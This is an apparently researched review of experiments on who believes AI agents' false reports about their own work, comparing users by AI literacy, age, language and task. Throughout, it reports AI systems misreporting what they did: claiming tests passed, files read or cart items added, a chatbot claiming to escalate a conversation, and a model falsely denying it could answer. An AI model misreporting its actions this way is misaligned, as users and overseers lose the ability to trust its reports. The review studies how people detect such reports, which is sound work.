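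In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university. Belief in the value of AI predicted how heavily students relied on it, while AI literacy predicted the way they relied on it. About a third were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and judged its output critically, and 4.5% were "dependent" users, who let it do much of their thinking. The study relied largely on self-reports and did not test whether strategic users caught more errors.

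People also become warier as an AI gains more freedom to act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for various tasks. Participants declined all three in 12% of choices about seeking advice and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them. The researchers asked about AI literacy at the start, but their main comparisons concern participants' values. The study measured willingness to hand over a task, and people who refuse never have to judge the AI's report on it.

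### Does higher literacy help or hurt?

These results are often quoted against each other, but they concern different things.

| Study | Measure of literacy | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Quiz | Willingness to use AI | Lower literacy, more willing; the reverse for tasks needing only logic or calculation |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Overestimating one's score with AI | Higher technical understanding, more overestimation |
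| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Telling one's right answers from wrong ones | No clear relation |
| Gao and colleagues | Self-rating | Share of a text written by AI | More awareness of limits, smaller share |

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with a quiz, while Fernandes and colleagues used self-ratings. Someone who scores badly on a quiz but thinks she understands AI well would therefore count as having low literacy in the first study and high literacy in the second. She could be both eager to use AI and overconfident about the results, which would fit both findings. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, so they would report both a good understanding of AI and a good score on the test. That habit alone could produce a correlation of 0.21, even if knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement.

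Being willing to use AI is also different from believing what it says. A rough way to connect the two is

false reports believed = tasks handed over × share of reports that are false × chance of believing a false one

If one in ten of an AI's reports is false, a user who hands over 20 tasks a month and believes 60% of the false reports will believe an average of 1.2 false reports a month. A more gullible user who believes 90% of them but hands over only 5 tasks a month will believe 0.45. Tully and colleagues' work is relevant to how many tasks users hand over, but it provides no evidence on how likely they are to believe a false report, which we would need to know to compare their gullibility.

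Koch describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken, so overconfidence does not always make people more likely to believe an AI. This may not apply to an AI's reports on its own work, where the user has no answer of her own to fall back on. An overconfident user might also assume that she would have noticed a problem and so never open the log, but none of these experiments tested that.

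None of this research shows whether people with higher AI literacy are more or less likely to believe an AI's false claims about its own actions. The best evidence, from Fernandes and colleagues, suggests that self-rated literacy makes little difference to discernment. No comparable result exists for tested literacy, which better measures what people know.

### How novices and computer scientists read strange output

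Knowledge may also affect how people interpret odd chatbot output. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of reactions to nonsensical output. People with a background in computer science or long experience with language models treated it as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord and found it uncanny and frightening.

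The same difference could affect whether people believe a claim like ChatGPT's statement to Allan Brooks that it was escalating their conversation to OpenAI. People who think of a chatbot as a program that sometimes produces faulty text can dismiss the claim as more faulty text, while people who think it acts on its own initiative have less reason to dismiss it, since such a system might report a conversation. If so, novices would be more likely to believe in powers that the AI lacks.

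There are three reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Fear might make novices distrust true reports as well as false ones. Experts do not always dismiss such claims as errors, as Steven Adler's case showed. Rapp and colleagues also studied obviously strange output, whereas a false report that 225 tests have passed looks exactly like a true one, so nothing in it would prompt a novice or an expert to ask what had gone wrong.

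### Does teaching AI literacy help?

A trial is needed to show whether teaching people about AI makes them better at catching an AI's false claims about its own actions, because correlations cannot establish cause. No known trial has used such claims. The closest is *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which tested an AI literacy workshop, after which students used a language model for a science task. The workshop had clearer effects on how students managed their use of the model than on how they rated their own knowledge and attitudes, and no single measure of those ratings changed reliably. The students' self-ratings also did not predict how they behaved or how well they did in the task.

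This result is encouraging for teaching, but it suggests that questionnaires can miss what students learn. A school that judged such a workshop by asking students how much they had learned might conclude that it had failed. This is also another reason to be careful with results based on self-rated literacy. However, managing a chatbot better during a science task is not the same as telling its true reports from false ones. Students who question everything the model says would look more careful even if they had become no better at finding its mistakes.

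Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that people can easily come to rely less on AI without learning to judge it. Before some participants started writing, the researchers showed them a chart of the AI's supposed answers to questions about values, such as how important family and religion were. The AI's share of the text averaged 24% in this group, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart. Nothing in the chart would help anyone tell a good suggestion from a bad one. A literacy course could likewise make people rely less on an AI's reports about its work without helping them tell which are true. They would then be like the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study, who accepted less bad advice but also less good advice.

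Whether an AI literacy course helps probably depends on what it teaches. Fernandes and colleagues' results give little reason to think that lessons on how language models work would help much, while Gao and colleagues' results give some reason to teach the models' limits. To help students spot false self-reports, lessons on limits need to be quite specific. Learning what a particular chatbot cannot do would help a student recognize false claims to have done those things, but a warning that coding agents sometimes invent test results would not tell her which reports to doubt. She would also need to know where the execution record is and how to find the test command in it, which partly takes technical skill.

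## Experiments on age and language

Age and language are obvious ways to group users because researchers can record them more easily than AI literacy. Neither by itself makes anyone believe a false report. A six-year-old and a seventy-year-old may both know little about chatbots, but for different reasons and perhaps with different results. None of the experiments in this section asked people to judge an AI's reports about its own actions. The closest ones present people with a wrong answer, or with a machine that has given wrong answers before, and observe whether they go along with it.

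### Young children and machines that make mistakes

Young children can stop trusting an unreliable machine faster than adults do. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word-guessing game with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names for it, heard which name the partner chose, and then chose one. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. A bell or buzzer gave the result after every round.

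| How often players copied the partner | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges cover the different versions of the game. A player who ignored the partner would match its choice about a third of the time. Once the errors began, copying fell by an average of 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and 33 points among adults. The fall among four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from that in either group. Older children were also warier while the partner was still right, and copied it less. An experimenter guided the children through the game on a video call while the adults played unsupervised, so the conditions were not quite equal.

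People can't tell from the sound of "lorp" whether it is the right name for an object, so the game measures how they use a source's record, not how well they spot a false statement. The buzzer marks the source's errors for them. A user gets no such signal when her agent falsely reports that a test passed. If she never finds out, she will count the report as a success and may trust the next one more.

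In one version, the partner said after each wrong answer that it had given the wrong name on purpose. After the woman had done this twice, only 7% of children copied her next suggestion, compared with 54% of adults. The adults recognised her bad intentions when the researchers asked, so perhaps they did not care much about winning. In another version, the partner apologised. Children of six and seven kept copying an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman, although the apology did not make the next answer right. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children of this age see a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere.

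Older users face a similar problem when a chatbot backs down after they object. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students cannot tell whether the chatbot now has the right information or is just agreeing with them. When a chatbot says "I've corrected that," it is making a claim about its own action, and that claim can be as false as its original report.

Very young children may judge machines more strictly than people. *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, learned made-up words from a voice assistant, a robot or a person. The children took the machines' past accuracy into account but trusted even people who had been wrong. Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes a study of three- to five-year-olds in which the younger ones accepted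 more from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both. Flanagan and colleagues found no overall difference between robot and human, so the stricter judgment of machines may be limited to the youngest children.

### When children have no record to go on

Children who have not seen a machine make mistakes often prefer it to a person. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six to choose between a voice assistant they knew, such as Alexa, and either another child or a teacher. Both sources answered the same science questions, one with a real explanation (for example, a light comes on because the circuit is complete and electricity flows) and the other with a circular one (the light comes on because the switch is on).

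Most children preferred the assistant's explanations to those of the other child or the teacher. They tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when circular, but split evenly on the teacher's circular explanations. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. Their second experiment, with the teacher, only partly supports this, because children sided with the assistant more often when its explanation was real rather than circular. Six-year-olds in that experiment leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds. The comparison favoured the assistant in one respect, since it was the device each child knew best, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture.

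A circular explanation is uninformative but not false. It resembles a work report that only repeats the user's request in the past tense, such as "I fixed the login page" in reply to "fix the login page". If children accept a circular explanation because it comes from a machine, they might accept such a report for the same reason, but a preference for one source over another does not show that they would.

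The preference also depends on the topic. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, an undated student poster about health questions, children chose grown-ups over chatbots 60% of the time and doctors over chatbots 98%.

In *The Minds That Matter*, an experimenter described robots as having different mental capacities, and children judged these robots to be better sources of information and better companions than a comparison robot. A chatbot that falsely claimed to remember or understand things might likewise make its other claims more believable. But an adult gave the descriptions in this experiment, and children may discount a machine's claims about its own abilities.

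### Older children and teenagers

Older children accept many of a chatbot's wrong answers. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran workshops for 26 girls from American middle schools (usually ages 11 to 14). The girls saw screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong, and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. They marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

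ChatGPT displayed working for one of the wrong answers, to a long multiplication. A girl who accepted the answer explained that ChatGPT "did the process of normal multiplication". Solyst and colleagues note that the working ChatGPT displays may be unrelated to how it reached its answer. If so, the working is a false self-report, an invented account of where the answer came from, and the girls took it as a reason to believe the answer. Of the experiments with children, this one comes closest to measuring belief in false self-reports, but the girls were judging whether the answer was right, not whether ChatGPT had done the steps.

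The working also helped some girls catch the error. In one of the two workshops, a few noticed something odd in it and did the multiplication themselves, and others copied them. Only 36% of that group accepted the answer, compared with 67% of the other group, where hardly anyone tried the multiplication. Acceptance was highest, at 73%, for wrong instructions on adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls could have tested these in seconds on a computer, but they had only a screenshot. These results fit the explanation that belief depends on how hard a claim is to check, although the groups were small and differed in their experience of computing.

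Teenagers had trouble judging ChatGPT's answers even when they could question it freely. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems each. Some of the necessary information was in a picture, so students who left it out of their questions would get a general answer that did not solve the problem. The students rated every answer, and the researchers recorded whether it contained what the problem required.

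The students' average discernment (d') was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They asked a follow-up question or reworded the original after only 8% of unsatisfactory answers. Students who were confident that they already knew the solution were no better at noticing bad answers. Those who reported more knowledge and use of generative AI were somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad (correlation −0.30). This fits the results for adults who rate their own AI literacy highly, but the questionnaire combined knowledge with frequency of use, so either could be responsible.

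Many of the unsatisfactory answers were true but irrelevant, so the experiment tested whether students noticed that something was missing more than whether they could recognise a falsehood. Noticing omissions also matters when users read an agent's report on its work, because the report can describe several real steps at length without mentioning that the agent skipped the one the user asked for.

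The acceptance rates do not show that children are more gullible than adults. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations, slightly more than the 59% among the middle-school girls Solyst and colleagues studied. The programmers and tutors in earlier experiments also accepted more than half of the wrong output they saw. The tasks differ too much to rank these groups, and a ranking would require an experiment that gave children and adults the same material.

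The college experiment also tested a remedy. Students who had to reflect while using ChatGPT accepted only 39.7% of its incorrect recommendations but still often followed the correct ones. Unlike a general warning, which just makes users more suspicious, reflection seems to have helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. It might work less well on an agent's report, where a user may have only the report to reflect on.

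Subject knowledge probably matters at every age. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites earlier research in which children were more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar subjects. The study itself helped children aged 6 to 11 find errors in an AI's reasoning by using puzzles, where they could see for themselves that an answer was wrong. Young children can also check facts when a task allows it, as four- to seven-year-olds did in an experiment with zebras and space aliens described in Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles*. An agent's past actions on a computer are an unfamiliar subject for almost everyone, and users can check little about them without the execution record.

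### What children mean by trust

Children of different ages may mean different things when they call a chatbot trustworthy. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues had 115 children aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Among other settings, the children chose how confident the chatbot should sound and how open it should be about its limits, each on a scale of 1 to 3.

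Elementary-school students set confidence at 2.68 on average, middle-school students at 2.62, and high-school students at 2.29. High-school students preferred more openness (2.59) than the younger groups (2.18 and 2.28). These age differences are tentative because the three groups attended different kinds of courses and only 15 of the children were in high school.

Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, of which five were meant to give wrong answers and another five to talk nonsense or wander off the subject. One student, whose two chatbots included one designed to be wrong, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. A child with this idea of trust could give a chatbot the highest trust rating without believing any of its answers. Comparing that child's rating with a seventeen-year-old's would not show which of the two was better at spotting false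 claims.

MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* reports that voice assistants seem less trustworthy to children because they often answer "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or Santa Claus. Training a chatbot on children's approval could therefore make it less likely to report its failures honestly, as training on simulated users' approval did in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

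*I am here for you* (2025) compared a chatbot that told a worried student it was proud of them with one that pointed out that AI has no feelings. The warmer style appealed to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones. This result does not show that vulnerable teenagers would also believe a chatbot's claims about what it has done, because a teenager can enjoy hearing that a chatbot is proud of her without believing it.

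### Older adults

Studies conflict on whether older people trust machines more than younger people do. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites some studies in which younger adults trusted voice assistants more than older adults did, and others in which younger adults had less trust in self-driving cars, customer-service chatbots and automation generally. It also describes a survey in which teachers were more likely than college students to say they would check information from generative AI, though their answers may not match what they actually do.

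In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, participants made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. Each additional year of age lowered the chance of relying on the advice by 0.36 percentage points. If the trend is linear, a 70-year-old would be about 16 points less likely to rely on it than a 25-year-old. But this figure covers good and bad advice together, so older participants could have rejected both equally, without being better or worse at telling them apart.

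Studies that used both correct and incorrect advice have found little effect of age. *But it sounded confident* asked people to judge a chatbot's medical advice. They mostly agreed with the accurate answers, but their reactions to inaccurate ones ranged from strong scepticism in some scenarios to notable agreement in others. Neither age nor gender had a clear effect on trust.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) also found no significant difference by age. Its participants were ASHAs, community health workers in India, who received correct and incorrect advice on clear-cut cases. Their odds of trusting advice were nearly four times as high when it was correct. With one version of the chatbot, they trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and followed only 9.1% of its incorrect advice, which implies a d' of about 2.6, far higher than the tutors and programmers achieved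 in earlier experiments. People can evidently judge AI advice well when the case is clear and they know the subject. More educated and experienced workers seemed less likely to follow bad advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the participants were all working, the result is weak evidence about people in their seventies or eighties.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), residents of an independent living facility for older people and a group of younger adults rated their trust in a feeding robot before and after it made errors. The older adults' ratings did not change significantly, while the younger adults' ratings were more likely to change. When the participants discussed whether they would use or buy such a robot, 83% of the older adults' comments were about matters other than performance, such as the lack of human company. Nearly half of the younger adults'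 comments were about performance. The older adults may have noticed the errors but based their ratings on something they cared about more, so their stable ratings do not show that they missed or forgave the errors.

At any age, people's ability to spot a liar in person is unlikely to determine whether they believe an AI's false claims about its own actions. A written work report has no facial or vocal cues, so even if older people were worse at reading those cues, they would be at no disadvantage here.

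### Separating age from experience

Older people have often had much less practice with chatbots, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of age. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults did not differ significantly in their trust in AI. But 47 of the younger adults had used a language model before, compared with only 9 of the older ones. A comparison of the age groups at the same level of experience would therefore include either just 9 older adults who had used one or just 9 younger adults who had not, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

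More experience with chatbots does not necessarily make people harder to mislead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested how accurately people answered questions after a chatbot gave them an answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, did worse. Trust helped when the chatbot was right, so it seems to have made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. But digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

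If familiarity and literacy have opposite effects, older people who start using chatbots could become easier to mislead unless they also learn how chatbots fail. An inexperienced 75-year-old might reject both true and false work reports because she is wary of the technology. This evidence doesn't show whether age still matters among people with the same experience. An experiment on false self-reports would have to recruit enough experienced older people and inexperienced younger people to find out.

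### Confident wording in different languages

Readers can respond differently to the same degree of confidence in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, followed by the first words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's..." They then decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages, so the differences are unlikely to come from one group being more trusting than another.

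The researchers separately measured how often AI models were wrong when they sounded certain. Multiplying the two rates gives what they call overreliance risk, an estimate of how often people would rely on a confident answer that was wrong. The results for the OpenAI model GPT-4o were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
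| Model's confident answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk of relying on a confident answer that was wrong was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. People relied on confident wording 1.19 times as often, and the model's confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often, so the model contributed more to the difference than the readers did. In French, people relied on confident wording less than in English, but the model's confident answers were wrong often enough that the overall risk was still higher, so French would have seemed safer than English in a study of readers alone.

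When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, it used weak wording such as "I think" or "maybe" in 59% of its Japanese answers, but people were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge often, so a hedge may be less of a warning to them. An agent that wrote the equivalent of "I think the tests passed" could therefore alert an English reader but not a Japanese one.

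Work reports usually consist of plain statements, such as "All tests pass", with neither hedges nor emphasis. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatically certain ones. Their own bilingual participants relied on plain statements somewhat less in French and German than in English. If this carried over to agents' reports, people reading in French or German might be a little more doubtful of a false claim stated plainly.

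But these participants saw only the words that introduced an answer, so they could not have told true answers from false ones. The experiment therefore measures readiness to accept AI output, not discernment. Participants were also deciding whether to look up a fact, whereas a user who doubts that a test ran often can't check so easily.

All of the participants also described themselves as advanced speakers of both languages. People who struggle with the language of a report may be more likely to miss a qualification or a detail that does not fit. They may also find it harder to check the report, because the commands and error messages in the execution record will often be in English, even if the agent writes its report in the user's own language. A Japanese office worker with good AI literacy might know where to find the record but be unable to read it.

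### When the model is less truthful to some users

AI models may also tell some users more falsehoods than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* with GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, command of English or country of origin. Of the questions, 817 targeted common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

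On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users or non-native speakers of English than when the models were given no biography. The effects on the science questions were less consistent, and GPT-4's small decline for less educated users was not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

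Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. In some of these refusals, it told the user it did not think it could give a confident answer, even though it answered the same question correctly for other people. That comes close to a false self-report, because the model was denying an ability it had. Most false reports in this field exaggerate what an AI has done or can do, but a false denial could also do harm, since a user who believed it might give up on a question the model could have answered. No real users took part, so the study does not show whether anyone would believe such a denial.

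Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. People who know little about a subject may give high ratings to answers that confirm their mistakes, and a model could learn to give such answers to users who seem less educated. In the same way, a model reporting on its own work might learn to treat broken English as a sign that the user is unlikely to object to a false claim of success. This is a guess that combines two lines of research, neither of which has tested it.

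These results describe three models that are long out of date, and the biographies were often caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. Few people tell a chatbot about their village and schooling, though a system that remembers earlier conversations could gather similar information. The newer models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did not exploit customers' lack of knowledge in particular, but that experiment measured sales pressure rather than correct answers, so a current model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neither experiment measured how often a model misreports its own work. Researchers could use logs of real tasks to check whether some users receive more false reports than others, if the logs included enough people who write in other languages or in imperfect English.

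## Experiments on the type of task

A programmer may catch an agent's false claim about a test but believe its false claim about an email, because she checks tests at work. If such differences are large, the type of task might predict belief in a false report better than the user's age, language or AI literacy does. No known experiment has compared belief in false reports across tasks. Researchers have instead asked people how much they trust an agent with different tasks, or had them check an agent's work when some of it was wrong.

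### What a user needs to catch a false report

Tasks can be sorted by what would expose a false report about them.

| What would expose it | Example of a false report | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something visible at once | "I changed the heading on the page" | A look at the page |
| Something checkable with effort | "I sent the email" | Time to open the sent folder or ask the recipient |
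| Something that takes skill to check | "All tests pass" | The ability to read the results and judge what the tests cover |
| Nothing the user can see | "I reported this conversation to the company" | Knowledge of what the product can do |

Whether a user can check an agent's claim can depend on what she has access to. An email sent from her own account leaves a copy in her sent folder, but one sent from the agent's account may leave nothing she can open. The same is true when an agent claims to have read every file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A patient user with the execution record could search it for each file's name, but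 without the record she would have little evidence to check the claim against.

A quick look can also make a false report seem true. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* found that an agent had not really updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. The new function was in the file but nothing called it, so someone who only checked that the function existed would have believed the report.

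### How students rated an agent on five tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent five tasks involving made-up documents and a test email account, and rated it after each task on scales of 1 to 5.

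| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

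Students trusted the agent least with the email and most with the internship recommendation, and their wish to approve its actions first was far stronger for the email than for any other task. Pochampally and colleagues say this is because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. They had labelled the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so a worse result may explain some of the lower trust.

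These ratings measure trust, not the ability to detect a false report. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, so they evidently assumed it had been sent. They could not have learned whether it had been sent by approving a draft. The wish to check the result, which is closer to doubting a report, did not differ reliably between tasks.

In the schedule task, the agent came closer to giving a misleading report. It saved a schedule as a file without being asked, and eight students said this surprised them. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the extra file. The students could notice this omission because a new file is visible in a folder, but there is no such trace when the agent reports an action it never took.

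### Plans that look right

Everyday users have trouble telling an agent's good plans from its bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to supervise an agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The agent worked on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip. For each task, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct, and three had flaws that the model had introduced itself.

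Some participants could edit the plans, while 127 had to accept them as written. The published results imply that these 127 people trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones, which gives a discernment (d') of zero. The measure is a little harsh because a flawed plan could still work. For example, when the agent paid the credit card bill without supervision, it succeeded 78% of the time despite its flawed plan.

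The currency task gives clearer evidence. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Among the people who could not edit the plan, 54% trusted the outcome. About half of this group had approved or corrected each action as it came up, and they did no better than those who had only watched the result arrive (56% trusted it, compared with 52%). The missing transaction resembles a missing test in that each action on screen looked reasonable, and users had to remember what they had asked for to notice that one was absent.

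He and colleagues also scored how often participants' trust matched the result. Among participants with no control over planning or execution, this score ranged from 37% for the trip to 94% for the alarms. Personal traits explained much less of the variation. Experience with automatic assistants had the strongest relationship with the score, and more experienced participants did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.20, or about 4% of the variation). But this comparison exaggerates the task's effect on belief, because someone who trusts everything will score well when the agent is right and badly when it is wrong. Trust in the unedited plans varied only from 81% to 96% across the six tasks, so the tasks differed more in whether the agent deserved trust than in whether people trusted it.

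### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it counts only cases in which the agent was wrong. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

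Participants found and fixed 39% of the hidden defects, but the rate depended heavily on the task. In the billing task, nine of 12 people noticed that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, only one of 12 noticed that the code merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% for self-described beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

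The range across tasks (8% to 75%) is therefore wider than the range across skill levels. The comparison is rough because most tasks had only 12 attempts, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Harder or easier defects would also have changed the result. Still, this is the best available evidence that the task can matter at least as much as the person. The evidence concerns defects in code, and the agent's checks really had passed. Participants took the passed checks to mean more than they did, which could also happen with an honest work report.

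Most people who missed a defect had tried to check the agent's work. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. So a user's confidence, or her having run a check, would be a poor sign that she had caught a false report.

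The visible failures have no comparable catch rate, since participants had to get the checks to pass before continuing. But a visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may not be real. If it is, the suspicion caused by a false report could fade quickly when an agent usually reports honestly.

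### Watching an agent use the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study includes the closest example in these experiments to belief in a false self-report. A participant asked the agent to add extra items to a pizza order. The agent's log stated that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. This is a single case, but it shows that a person used to technology can accept a false report even when the evidence is easy to check.

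In the same study, an agent comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium often couldn't find the youth price and invented an estimate. This happened in six attempts, and participants noticed in only three.

In the third study, participants judged finished answers to research questions, half of them wrong. They had the agent's full account of its steps, with screenshots, and could use the web. Some answers came with a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to the relevant step. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with the display and without it. With the display, they found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one (4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 without it).

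This may be partly because the display relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. A summary built this way can make a false self-report more convincing. The execution record would be better evidence.

Experts in a different field had similar trouble in *EduPanel* (2026), where they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even experts may therefore be less likely to notice when a report exaggerates slightly than when it invents a whole task.

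### When checking is cheap or well paid

People over-rely less on an AI when its answers are easier to check, as expected if they over-rely to avoid the effort of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze alone, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further.

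Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. This is some evidence against the idea that people believe by default, unless the reward itself made them suspicious. In the maze tasks, participants could see everything they needed to check an answer on the screen. Higher pay wouldn't help a user check an AI's claim about running tests if she couldn't open the test log.

Checking a real agent's work often takes too much effort to be worthwhile. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) usually waited until the agent had finished, then reviewed its history from the beginning. To catch errors as they happened, they had to watch constantly, and one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. Fewer people also feel able to check harder tasks. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, 86% of participants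 felt able to verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, compared with 59% for a complex one.

People may then choose a check that takes little effort but is nearly worthless. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Asking the same chatbot is an especially weak check on a false self-report, because an agent that claimed to have run a test can repeat the claim.

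### Explanations and sources

An explanation that takes effort to check can make wrong output more believable, as it did for the tutors and programmers in earlier experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from the effect of links to sources. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

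| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The d' and c values are calculated from the published percentages. Discernment is negative in two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the individual values. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, while sources led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

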